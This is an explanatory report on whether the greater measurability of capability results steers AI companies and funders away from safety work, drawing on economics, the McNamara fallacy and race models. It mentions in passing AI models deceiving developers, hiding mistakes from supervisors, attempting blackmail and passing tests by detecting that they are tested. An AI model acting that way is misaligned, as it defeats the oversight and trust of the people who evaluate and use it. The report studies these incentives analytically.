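# Does unequal measurability steer AI companies and funders toward capability work?

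## The claim and the ideas behind it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) do both capability work and safety work. Capability work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do more or perform better, such as by writing longer programs or solving harder mathematics problems. Safety work is research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against their developers' intentions. Some projects do both. Critics of the industry complain that capability work gets far more money and staff, and one explanation attributes the imbalance to how easily each kind of work can be measured rather than to motive.

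The proposed explanation is that capability results are easier to measure than safety results, meaning that people can more cheaply, precisely and quickly turn them into numbers that others accept. Those numbers attract investment, promotion and publicity, so effort goes to capability work even where the people in charge value safety. Some researchers dispute that safety is harder to measure, but the rest of this report assumes that it is.

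A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A programming benchmark might hold several hundred bugs from real software, each with automatic tests that a correct repair will pass. An engineer can run the model overnight and have a percentage by morning, which an investor or a journalist can compare with a rival's. Her colleague might spend months studying whether the model would mislead its developers if it had something to gain. His result may be a long memo reporting that it did not do so in the situations he tried, and a sceptical reader will ask about the situations he did not try. If his work succeeds completely, it prevents harm, and nobody can count the harms that never happened.

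Scores matter because most of the people who hand out rewards cannot judge the work directly. A manager deciding which of two engineers from different teams to promote has to rely on something she can compare, and so does an investor choosing between companies. People and budgets then move toward the work that is rewarded. Economists model this shift formally as the multitask problem, in which rewarding one measured task draws effort away from another that the employer measures badly or not at all.

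The claim doesn't require anyone in this chain to be indifferent to safety or to lie about it, which makes it harder to test. A company whose managers care only about money could divide its staff the same way as one whose managers care about safety but budget by scores. The fact that capability work gets more money is therefore weak evidence for the claim. Better evidence would test a particular link in the chain, such as whether people with unscored results do worse in their careers or whether funding shifts when scores change.

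### The McNamara fallacy

The usual name for this kind of mistake comes from marketing. On 15 October 1971, Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist who ran a marketing and research firm, gave the speech "The New Odds" at a marketing strategy conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. Zornow (1971), in *The Meaning of Marketing*, addressed the same club that day.

Yankelovich took the name from Robert McNamara, who had been president of the Ford Motor Company before he served as US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, and who relied heavily on figures in both jobs. The speech was not an attack on the man. Yankelovich called him brilliant and dedicated, as Jono, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, records, and he thought the method had real strengths. His complaint was about what happens when managers apply it too literally, which he described as a slide in four steps:

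1. They measure whatever is easy to measure. This is "okay as far as it goes".
2. They disregard what is not easy to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. This is "artificial and misleading".
3. They presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. This is "blindness".
4. They say that what is hard to measure does not exist. This is "suicide".

A month later, the magazine *Sales Management* printed a slightly changed version, which Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces. In the magazine, the step about disregarding things refers to what "can't be measured", while the speech said "can't be easily measured". The speech's wording fits AI better, because the argument about AI concerns results that are expensive or slow to score, and few people think that safety can't be measured at all.

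The magazine version also defines the mistake as measuring only the parts of a complex problem that are easy to quantify, either because the other parts are difficult to measure or because one assumes that they cannot matter much. The claim about AI depends only on the first reason. A research director can believe firmly that safety matters, and so never reach "blindness", yet still spend the budget meeting on the things she has figures for. The full McNamara fallacy (deciding by what can be counted and treating the rest as unimportant) therefore goes further than the claim requires.

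Yankelovich's own illustration came from research he had done for Ford in McNamara's time, which covered both demographic figures and the meanings people attached to small cars. By Jono's account, Ford dropped the meanings as it assessed the research and kept the less significant figures. According to a reply to a reader on Sketchplanations, the fallacy got its name from this episode, not from McNamara's conduct of the Vietnam War. In other accounts, Yankelovich blamed the same habit for the American defeat in that war. He also measured intangible things himself, including public confidence. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a speech he gave to the same club, possibly the same one, in which he reported that public confidence in business's ability to balance profit and service had dropped from an average of 56 per cent in the years through 1969 to 29 per cent in 1970. One can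 read him as asking managers to do the harder measuring, as well as to respect what they have not measured.

The Vietnam War nevertheless became the standard example. If armies win by inflicting damage, the number of enemy dead is a plausible measure of progress, and American commanders could count bodies far more easily than they could assess morale or political support. In early 1962 Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general, reportedly told McNamara that his list of metrics lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in, but when he heard that it meant the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, he erased it and remarked sarcastically that he could not measure it.

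Events lower down the hierarchy are closer to the claim about AI. The magazine Guernica describes pressure for high body counts passing from the Pentagon through General William Westmoreland in Saigon to patrols in the countryside. A high count was "crucial for promotion in the officer corps", according to a passage it quotes, and many senior officers set production quotas for their units. An officer who thought the count was worthless could still need a high one. Commanders on short tours wanted results they could show quickly, and staff officers on short assignments had little reason to devise a better system, even though the existing one generated 14,000 pounds of reports a day.

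How much the example proves is debatable. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and strategy, rejects the two common criticisms of the body count, that it was inaccurate and that it measured the wrong thing. It concludes that any tool for measuring progress in war has limits that a better metric will not remove. Its view on accuracy has some merit, because deaths that American and South Vietnamese forces had no chance to count may have offset the inflated reports. The war is therefore weak evidence that a bad metric loses wars. It is better evidence that a count which decides promotions changes what ambitious people spend their time on, and the claim about AI needs only this narrower point.

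### Neglect and corruption

Those two criticisms of the body count describe different failures, though discussions of metrics often treat them as one. Neglect means that things nobody measures lose attention, money and staff. Corruption affects the measure itself, once people have a reason to push it up.

Goodhart's law is one of two well-known laws about how measures become corrupted. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with some measure of the money supply and start using that measure to guide policy. Banks and borrowers then change their behaviour, and spending and the measure stop moving together. The popular wording of the law is later and much broader: a measure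 that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a similar point about social statistics in 1976. Campbell's law is that the more a quantitative indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. His example was the school achievement test. He thought test scores may well be valuable indicators of what pupils have learned under normal teaching, but once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too. Much depends on how people use a figure. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, contrasts diagnostic use, such as a police department consulting crime reports to decide where to send its cars, with managers' use of measurement to reward and punish, which leads to gaming.

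What is hard to measure can be neglected even when nobody games the measures. Schools provide examples of this as well as of corruption. The mathematician Richard Hamming, whom Jono quotes, remarked that training is easy to measure and education hard, so final exams lean towards training. This can happen even when the exam is honest. Trials of drugs for advanced cancers are a starker case. They often use as their main result the time before the disease gets worse, which doctors can measure accurately. Critics object that patients care more about how long and how well they live, and that an accurate figure for the time before the disease gets worse can reveal little about either.

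In AI, corruption might occur when a company lets the problems from a programming benchmark slip into its model's training data. The model has in effect seen the answers, so its score rises by ten points even though it programs no better than before. Customers find out, investors learn to discount the benchmark, and somebody has to build a new one.

To illustrate neglect, suppose instead that the benchmark is sound, nobody has cheated, and the ten points are a real improvement. The programming team puts the figure at the top of its budget request for next year. A team of the same size has been studying whether the model hides its mistakes from its supervisors. It has written a careful memo, but the memo contains no figure that anyone outside the team would recognise. The programming team gets five new posts and the other team gets none.

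The claim about AI rests mainly on this second kind of case. Corruption alone would explain why published capability scores are too high, but not why capability work draws effort that safety work does not. Repairing a corrupted benchmark might even make the neglect worse, because investors will put more money behind a score they trust. Corruption does add a little to the neglect, since inflated scores exaggerate the return on capability work. It is a larger worry for proposals to score safety too, because a safety score that decides budgets would come under the same pressure as any other. One likely result is safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

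Neglect can also occur within safety work through the streetlight effect, the habit of studying what is easy to study instead of what matters most. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there than where he dropped them. A company could have a large safety staff but assign most of them to count how often a model refuses offensive requests, and hardly anyone to the memo about concealed mistakes. Headcount alone would not show this imbalance.

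### The funders and the three positions

Funders differ in why they care about benchmark scores. Investors want a return, so they treat a score mostly as a clue to future revenue, and they may not need it when they can see the revenue itself. Philanthropic grantmakers, meaning foundations and wealthy donors, expect no money back, and some of them deliberately fund safety work. If measurability steers their decisions, it should affect which safety projects they choose, or make them reluctant to give more to a field that cannot demonstrate results, more than it makes them prefer capability work. Governments pay for research and buy AI systems, and officials have to justify that spending to legislatures and auditors, who tend to ask for figures. Governments also want national advantage, and might favour capability work for that reason even if no benchmarks existed.

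The claim could therefore be true of one group but not another. Grantmakers are an especially useful case because the pursuit of profit, the most obvious rival explanation, does not apply to them directly.

People who accept that capability work gets the larger share disagree about why. Some attribute it to measurement. They say that people put their effort into work that can be scored, that this is mostly capability work, and that good intentions inside companies do little to change this. Others attribute it to profit and competition. They say that customers pay for capable systems, that a company that slows down falls behind its rivals, and that companies would race even without benchmarks to record their progress. A third group accepts much of the measurement view but thinks better ways of measuring safety would correct the pattern, because safety work would then have results that managers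 and funders can recognise and reward.

The measurement and commercial explanations differ most sharply on what would happen if a safety score became available that was as cheap to run and as widely trusted as a good programming benchmark. If measurement drives the pattern, money and careers should shift towards whatever the new score rewards, though the score might still miss the most important safety questions. If profit and competition drive it, not much should change unless customers or regulators start to insist on a good result. The two explanations can also overlap. An investor may follow benchmark scores because she expects them to predict profits, in which case commercial pressure affects decisions about staff and projects through the scores.

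## The case that effort follows what is scored

The most precise argument that effort follows what is scored comes from economic theory about ordinary jobs. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good data on each employee's output. Their explanation is the multitask problem, in which a bonus for one part of a job makes people take time from the other parts.

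One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and instead drill the basic skills that appear in standardised tests. Similarly, rewarding an AI company's researchers for benchmark results could lead them to neglect safety work.

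### The model

An employer (the principal, in economists' terms) wants work done by an employee (the agent), who chooses how much effort, t, to put into each task. The employer cannot see the effort, only a result, x, which equals the effort plus a random error. The variance of that error, σ², is the measure's noise. A programming benchmark has little noise if better engineering reliably produces a higher score. An investigation into whether a model deceives its developers has a lot of noise, because finding nothing may mean that the model is honest or that the tests were poor.

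The employer pays a fixed sum plus an amount a for each unit of x. This straight-line pay is a simplification, but Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown earlier that it is the best scheme when employees can watch their results build up and adjust their effort along the way. Holmström (2016) gives the intuition in his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. A salesperson with a monthly target will delay sales until the next month once she has reached the target or has no hope of reaching it. With a constant commission, she gains nothing by delaying them.

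A noisy measure makes part of the wage depend on luck. Employees dislike that risk, so they will take the job only if the fixed sum makes up for it. In the model, this risk costs the employer ½·r·a²·σ², where r is the employee's aversion to risk. Each extra unit of effort also costs the employee more than the one before, and C stands for how steeply that cost rises.

The employee adds effort until one more unit would cost her exactly a. The employer can predict this, and picks the a that leaves the most value after both costs. A higher rate brings more effort, but the cost of risk grows with the square of the rate, so beyond some point raising it further is a waste. For a task that does not interact with the employee's other tasks, the best rate is:

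a = B / (1 + r·C·σ²)

B is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort. Suppose two tasks are worth the same and B, r and C all equal 1. If the noise is 0.25, the best rate is 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the noise is 4, the best rate is 1/5, or 0.2. When t units of effort cost the employee t²/2, her effort equals the rate, so she puts four times as much effort into the task that is measured more precisely.

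Effort can therefore follow measurability even when the employer values both tasks equally and makes no mistakes. But in this version the two tasks do not compete for effort. The noisily measured task gets little effort because rewarding it makes the employee's pay depend heavily on luck, and abolishing the bonus for the other task would not increase that effort. The complaint about AI companies is that capability work draws effort away from safety work, which requires the tasks to compete.

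### Competition for the same hours

Two tasks compete when effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, as it does when both come out of the same working day. Holmstrom and Milgrom take the case of a teacher whose success with basic skills the school can measure and whose success with higher-order thinking it cannot measure at all. They assume that she teaches some higher-order thinking anyway, because she wants to. Applied to a researcher, with 1 for benchmark work and 2 for safety work, their formula for the best rate on benchmark results is:

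a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how steeply the cost of each kind of work rises, and C₁₂ describes how strongly the two compete. The employer loses C₁₂/C₂₂ units of safety effort for each extra unit of benchmark effort. The numerator is therefore the value of the benchmark effort minus the value of the safety effort it displaces, and the denominator again corrects for risk.

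An invented example shows the size of the effect. The noise is 0.25 and everything else except C₁₂ equals 1. With no competition between the tasks (C₁₂ = 0), the best rate is 0.8, as before. With moderate competition (C₁₂ = 0.5), it drops to about 0.42. If safety effort is also worth three times as much as benchmark effort, the best rate is about −0.42, so the employer should charge staff for good benchmark results. But staff who can freely lower their own scores would do so to avoid the charge, and the best rate can then be zero, even for a benchmark with no noise.

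The conclusion that benchmark pay harms safety depends on the sign of C₁₂. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward benchmark results more strongly than it otherwise would. When C₁₂ is −0.5 and both kinds of effort are worth the same, the best rate is about 1.26. Someone who believes that studying an AI model's faults also helps engineers improve its scores can therefore accept the economic model and still reject the conclusion.

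Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result, Proposition 1, covers the most severe competition between tasks for a worker's time. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The builder doesn't care which of these he spends an hour on, and he will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, since people enjoy some work. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the builder gives no attention to the things she cannot measure.

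Under these conditions she should pay a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk. With no bonus, he does not care how he divides his hours, so he will follow her instructions. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time would lead him to put every hour into speed, making the job worthless. A penalty for finishing on time would make him neglect speed and work fewer hours. Measuring the completion date more accurately would not help her, because the problem comes from the work she cannot measure.

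The conditions are strict, and an AI company probably does not meet the last one. Customers can pay for a capable model that nobody has studied carefully for deception, so a company that neglects safety work still has something to sell. Researchers also probably prefer one of the two kinds of work to the other. A milder example is closer to their situation.

### An illustration with ten hours

Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher has ten hours to divide between benchmark work and safety work. Her employer pays her an amount *a* for each hour of benchmark work and nothing for safety work, which it cannot measure. She cares about safety and values *s* hours of safety work at 5·ln(*s*), so each further hour adds less than the one before. She moves hours into benchmark work until the last hour of safety work is worth *a* to her. That happens when 5/*s* = *a*, so she spends 5/*a*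 hours on safety.

Suppose the value of her work to the company is the square root of the product of the two amounts of time. Each kind of work is then worth more when she does more of the other, and neither is worth anything alone.

| Pay per hour of benchmark work | Hours on safety | Hours on benchmarks | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

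The researcher cares about safety equally in the top and bottom rows, but between them her benchmark hours rise by 80 per cent and the value of her work falls by 40 per cent. A manager who saw only the benchmark results would think the higher pay had worked.

The best bonus rate in this example is 1. At 0.5 or below, the researcher would spend all ten hours on safety, and the value of her work would be zero because no one would be improving the model. She needs a bonus to do anything else because she prefers safety work, unlike the builder, who had no preference between his tasks and needed no bonus. An employer therefore has to know roughly what its staff care about before it can set the rate.

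### Why an employer would let it happen

This theory is awkward support for the claim about AI, because it explains why sensible employers avoid drawing effort away from unmeasured work and does not predict that they will fail to. The employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model knows that the unmeasured task is valuable, foresees that a bonus will draw effort away from it, and reduces the bonus. Holmström concludes more generally in his lecture that an employer can encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for whatever poor measure exists or by paying less for the work that competes with it.

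Many employers do behave this way. Holmström points out that most employees are on fixed pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and that those who do often check quality carefully as well. Fast-food chains own some of their restaurants and franchise the rest. A franchisee pays the chain at most 10 per cent of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this difference by the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. The franchisee owns that value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a hired manager with a large sales bonus might run it down.

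For the claim about AI to hold, something must stop the employer from weakening the incentive. The employer might not value safety enough to weaken it. In the example above, a company that cared only about benchmark hours would be happy with the bottom row. But then the problem would come mainly from the employer's priorities, not from measurement.

A better candidate is that the employer values safety but cannot see what it is losing. In a real company, nobody can see the figures in the last column of the table. Holmström gives the example of BP, whose exploration arm was encouraged to be more aggressive before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Successful exploration was easy to measure, but it was hard to measure how strictly staff followed the safety rules, and a slight delay in repairing a faulty part or a backup system can look almost free of risk. Holmström thinks the pressure for measurable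 results was likely one of the causes of the spill, though he acknowledges that there are many different explanations for it.

He also discusses Wells Fargo, an American bank with a reputation for prudence, which measured its branch managers' sales daily. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its good reputation. The case is a less exact parallel than BP because the managers gamed a measure rather than neglecting something unmeasured. It does show that a well-regarded employer can keep a strong incentive when weakening it would have cost far less.

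### From investors to researchers

Even an employer that can see the loss may tolerate it if other people judge the employer by its scores. A company that trains large AI models needs a great deal of money, and investors decide how much it gets. They can quickly compare companies' benchmark scores, but they have no similar way to rank companies on safety. The company is then in the same position as the researcher with ten hours. Its executives move staff and computing power toward work that will raise the scores, and they set managers' targets accordingly. Managers consider those targets when they decide whom to promote. A researcher who wants to be promoted can see that she should work on raising scores, although nobody above her has said that safety is unimportant.

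Holmström argues that the multitask problem arises in much the same way when people work for promotion, status and the good opinion of their superiors, so researchers need not be paid by benchmark score for it to affect them. Employees learn from performance indicators what management wants, and he thinks these indicators can have a surprisingly strong effect with only a modest bonus attached, or none. Career incentives can also become lopsided, because some results are more visible than others. Firms can weaken these incentives by basing promotion on seniority, but that also gives people less reason to do anything well.

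The link between investors and the company is the hardest to weaken. In Holmström's view, part of the advantage that firms have over markets is that a firm can combine weak incentives with rules about what its employees may do. A manager can stop rewarding benchmark results in her own department, but an investor who does the same cannot stop other investors from rewarding them, and the company will pursue the results that attract funding. This is the strongest form of the claim because it explains how a company could fully understand the multitask problem and still have it.

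An investor who follows benchmark scores because they predict revenue has not been misled, and would have favoured capability work without them. Unequal measurability therefore affects investors' choices only if they would pay for safety when they could see it. They might, for example, because a serious accident could destroy a company and they cannot tell which company is most likely to have one. That is plausible, but the theory does not establish it.

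### Giving the tasks to different people

A company might try to avoid the problem by having different people do the two kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical employees. They found that the employer should never make both responsible for the same task, because each would then bear the risk of its noisy measure. They also found that one employee should get all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives and a heavier workload, and the other should get all the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives and a lighter workload.

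The workloads differ because a harder-working employee needs a higher rate to keep going, and a high rate is expensive when the measure is noisy. Once the employer has separated the tasks, strong incentives do no damage, because the person who has them has no hard-to-measure work to neglect. An AI company with a separate safety team has done roughly this, so its safety researchers do not have to choose between working on a benchmark and writing a memo.

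But Holmstrom and Milgrom take as given how much attention each task should receive in total. In a company, a manager has to decide how many posts and how much computing power each team gets. If her superiors judge her by benchmark results, she faces the same temptation as the researcher with ten hours, and the distortion occurs in her budget instead of the researcher's timetable. How well separating the jobs works as a remedy therefore depends on who sets the budgets.

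### Tests in real workplaces

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports the clearest test of whether people respond to incentives in this way, a factory experiment at five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs, such as packing alarm devices or fitting components into clock modules. Managers recorded how many units each worker produced, but they inspected no more than 5 per cent of the units for quality and kept no record of who had made a faulty one. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit and trace defects to individual workers.

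After a baseline period, each worker had one round with a bonus and one without, typically a day each, and the researchers chose at random who got the bonus first. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24 per cent higher than baseline output, and was worth about 40 per cent of base pay. In the round without the bonus, workers received a letter encouraging them to work hard, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the money from the effect of attention from management. The letter alone raised output by about 9 per cent over the baseline.

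The bonus raised output by a further 16.2 per cent. It also raised the defect rate, the share of possible mistakes that workers made, by 72.4 per cent relative to the round without the bonus.

These averages combine two groups of firms with very different results. At firms that normally paid a flat hourly wage, workers raised output by 29 per cent, but their defect rate rose by 97 per cent. At firms that already paid by the piece, the bonus raised output by only 3.7 per cent, and the increase in defects was not statistically significant. In the published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise report a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. They attribute the difference to piece-rate workers already working near their limit, so that a further reward for quantity could do little to raise their output.

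The same could be true of AI researchers. If they have been competing on benchmark results for years, one more prize for a high score might have almost no visible effect, even if the earlier incentives had a large effect. Someone who studied only the new prize would then wrongly conclude that benchmark incentives did no harm.

Other field tests have had mixed results. Hong and colleagues review experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay for teachers improved pupils' results on the rewarded measures without harming results on the unrewarded ones. An earlier bonus experiment by Hossain and List (2012), in one of the same Chinese factories, also found no loss of quality, but it used tasks whose quality managers could observe.

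Hong and colleagues think this is the main reason for the disagreement. In most of the earlier studies, workers knew that their employer could see the unrewarded part of the job, and they expected to keep working for that employer. A study of journal referees by Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) fits this explanation. Paying referees to meet a deadline made them faster and did not affect the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities. It slightly shortened their reports to the manuscripts' authors, to whom they were anonymous.

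The factory experiment therefore supports the model for cases where the employer cannot see the work that suffers. Safety work at an AI company only partly fits this condition. A manager may be unable to score a colleague's investigation, but she can read his memo and judge it, and he knows that she will. The experiment also ran in short sessions, typically of three days, and involved routine work in which the workers had little personal stake. People who went into safety research because they fear what AI might do may be less willing to neglect it than factory workers are to neglect quality checks.

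### The same pattern in society at large

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument about society as a whole in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay's first part, "You get what you measure", contrasts easily measured goals with similar goals that are harder to measure. Persuading someone is easier than helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. Christiano thinks that institutions already favor the easy goals and that machine learning will strengthen this tendency.

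His reason is that people can pursue a measurable goal by trial and error. To win someone's vote, a campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work. To help that voter decide whether the candidate would be good for the country, she needs to understand the question, because she can't quickly check whether she has succeeded. AI systems can try far more strategies than people can, so progress on measurable goals speeds up while progress on the others does not.

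Christiano expects people to correct the worst results for a while by choosing better measures and banning obvious abuses. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to oversee, and correcting them would also depend on trial and error toward some measurable goal. Companies would profit by manipulating their customers, and police forces would create a sense of security by hiding their failures. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

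He offers this as a forecast, with little evidence that institutions favour measurable goals as strongly as he describes. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong forum post, expresses doubt that the scenario is likely enough to be worth worrying about, though it doesn't call its objections decisive. According to the post, his argument depends on the gap between easy and hard goals being much larger for machine learning than for people and the institutions they have built.

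Christiano writes about what AI systems will do to society, but his point about trial and error also applies to AI companies, and it does not depend on pay. An engineer with a good benchmark can test twenty changes to a model overnight and keep the three that raise the score. A colleague who studies deception has no such test and may need months to learn whether an idea works. Capability work would then advance faster even in a company that paid everyone a fixed wage and promoted people by seniority. The changes to pay and promotion that follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would not reduce this advantage, but a quick and reliable test for deception would.

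## The case that profit and competition explain the pattern

People who attribute the pattern to profit and competition think that companies would favour capability work even if they could measure safety perfectly. They cite customer demand and the fear of falling behind, and they stress that much of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people who never bought it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made the argument most fully in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI. They first explain why a profit-seeking company would invest in safety. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, and the company that sells it risks lawsuits, tighter regulation and damage to its reputation. They argue that AI companies have these incentives too, but that the incentives appear to be weaker than in other industries.

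### Harm that falls on other people

Part of the weakness comes from buyers' poor information. They cannot judge how safe an AI system is, any more than an airline passenger can judge the aircraft's software, so they won't pay extra for a safer one. A trusted safety score would ease this problem.

It would do much less about harm to third parties. When a court uses a biased program to decide who stays in jail before trial, the program harms the accused rather than the court, which is the customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of sexual images that people make of others without consent, which harm the victims.

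Measuring harm accurately would not always be enough to make a profit-seeking company prevent it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a perfectly accurate test shows that a model will do $50 million of harm, of which the company will bear only $5 million, through lost sales and lawsuits. A safeguard that prevents all the harm costs $10 million. A company that cares only about profit will not build it, because it would spend $10 million to save $5 million. Better measurement cannot change that decision, because the company already knows the exact size of the harm. A law that made the company pay the full $50 million would change it.

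The gap is wider for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage and the company was worth $100 billion, the victims could recover at most a tenth. Askell and colleagues therefore expect companies to give the worst outcomes too little weight. Smaller claims may fail as well, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice when developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

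### The cost of slowing down

Safety work takes staff and money, and it can delay a release. Delay can do lasting harm to a company if the first to market gains a lasting advantage, such as customers who find it hard to switch. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in roughly the same positions as before but with more dangerous products, and no company can slow the race alone, even if all of them would prefer that.

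Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they have not raced each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost of a failure. They also admit that late entrants often do better than pioneers, which would give AI companies less reason to hurry.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closest to testing whether good measurement would be enough. In its economic model, two companies each decide whether to release a product now or spend the first period testing it, and both may release too early even when the test is perfect.

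An invented example follows their reasoning. Two companies have built similar models, and there is an even chance that both have the same dangerous fault. A company that releases now earns 10 this year if its model is safe and pays 12 in damages if it is not, so on average it loses 1. A company that waits earns nothing this year but learns for certain whether the fault exists. If the models are safe, each company earns 10 next year, unless only one released early, in which case that company earns 14 and the other earns 6.

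If both companies wait, each can expect 5. If both release now, each can expect 4. But if one releases while its rival waits, it can expect 6 and the rival only 3. Each company does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and both do worse than if they had waited.

The test in this example is accurate but slow. If it took an afternoon, both companies would run it before release and neither would fall behind. Measurability includes speed, so competition and poor measurement produce this result together. The company with the $10 million safeguard is better evidence that capability would dominate under perfect scoring, because it would make the same choice with an instant test. A company with no close rivals could spend the $10 million out of conscience, but a company in a tight race may feel that it can't.

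Competition can also lead companies to delay releases. Choi and colleagues find that when testing is unreliable and the two products are very similar, a company may wait for its rival to release first and discover the dangers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by the economists and political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and dividing the same total among more companies shifts it towards speed. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI would do it more harm than good, because a company that dropped out would still be hit by a catastrophe and would lose its chance of winning.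 *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article in UChicago News, connects this result to executives who warn publicly about AI while investing billions in it. The commercial explanation, like the measurement one, can account for companies whose leaders sincerely care about safety.

The conclusions of these models depend on what their builders assume about the value of winning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It added that releasing risky AI models could damage a company's reputation, which might give the company a stronger reason to invest in safety over the long term.

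### Who gets the blame

Whether reputation works that way depends on whom customers blame. If a model cannot fix a customer's program, a rival can show that its own model does, and the customer can switch the same afternoon. A rival has much less evidence to offer a customer whose model tried to blackmail them, because such failures are rare and a model that has never had one may just have been lucky. That customer may give up on AI altogether, in which case the company at fault bears only part of the loss and its competitors bear the rest.

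An accident at one AI company could cost its rivals customers, so every company gains when one of them prevents an accident. Each therefore has a reason to spend less on prevention than the industry as a whole would want. Companies would also have a reason to share their safety research but keep their capability research secret.

Psychologists have found some support for the idea that blame spreads. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) ran two experiments with about 700 people each. Participants read about a human or AI assistant that either behaved normally or deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, the bad conduct lowered people's opinion of assistants of the same kind, about equally for chatbots and humans. In the second, the assistant had a name and participants judged AIs or humans in general.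 The bad conduct still lowered their opinion of AIs, but not of humans.

The participants read a short story and did not choose between companies or spend money. A customer who knows that one developer's model misbehaved might think worse of AI in general and still switch to another developer.

Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found in *Algorithmic Transference* that people generalise more broadly from the failures of AI systems in government than from human failures. Many of these AI failures were ordinary mistakes, such as wrong decisions about welfare benefits, which are closer to a lack of capability than to blackmail. If people also hold ordinary mistakes against AI in general, the contrast between the two kinds of failure is not sharp enough to support the argument.

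The contrast also depends on measurement. A hundred test tasks are usually enough to show that a model which solves 80 per cent of them is better than one which solves 50 per cent. A company would need about 30,000 representative conversations without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 conversations. A model that can detect when it is being tested might pass anyway. With a cheap test that customers trusted, a company could prove after a rival's accident that its own model was safer, and the customers the rival lost would switch to it instead of leaving the market.

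The argument about blame is therefore part of both explanations. Companies underinvest in safety because they cannot capture the commercial benefit of being safer, and they cannot capture it partly because nobody can measure which companies are safer. A good test would remove that part of the problem, but it would not make companies pay for harm to outsiders or help with a catastrophe so large that no customers were left to switch to a safer company.

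### Safety work that pays

Companies also have a commercial reason to do some safety work. The main example is training models to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer those people prefer. This makes models more helpful and teaches them to refuse some harmful requests. Customers notice both, so a company can expect to earn back at least part of the cost.

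Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how far the market will fund work of this kind. One developer sells access to a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The cost to the agency of each unit it sells is:

c = a + b / n^β

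Here n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly more data reduces that penalty. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the penalty.

Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's combined profit, because a business with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. Competition therefore increases safety work in one part of the market, contrary to the simplest version of the commercial explanation. The developer, however, may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the gain. The model covers only frequent, low-impact errors, not catastrophes, and it counts harm to outsiders only to the extent that the harm costs the businesses money.

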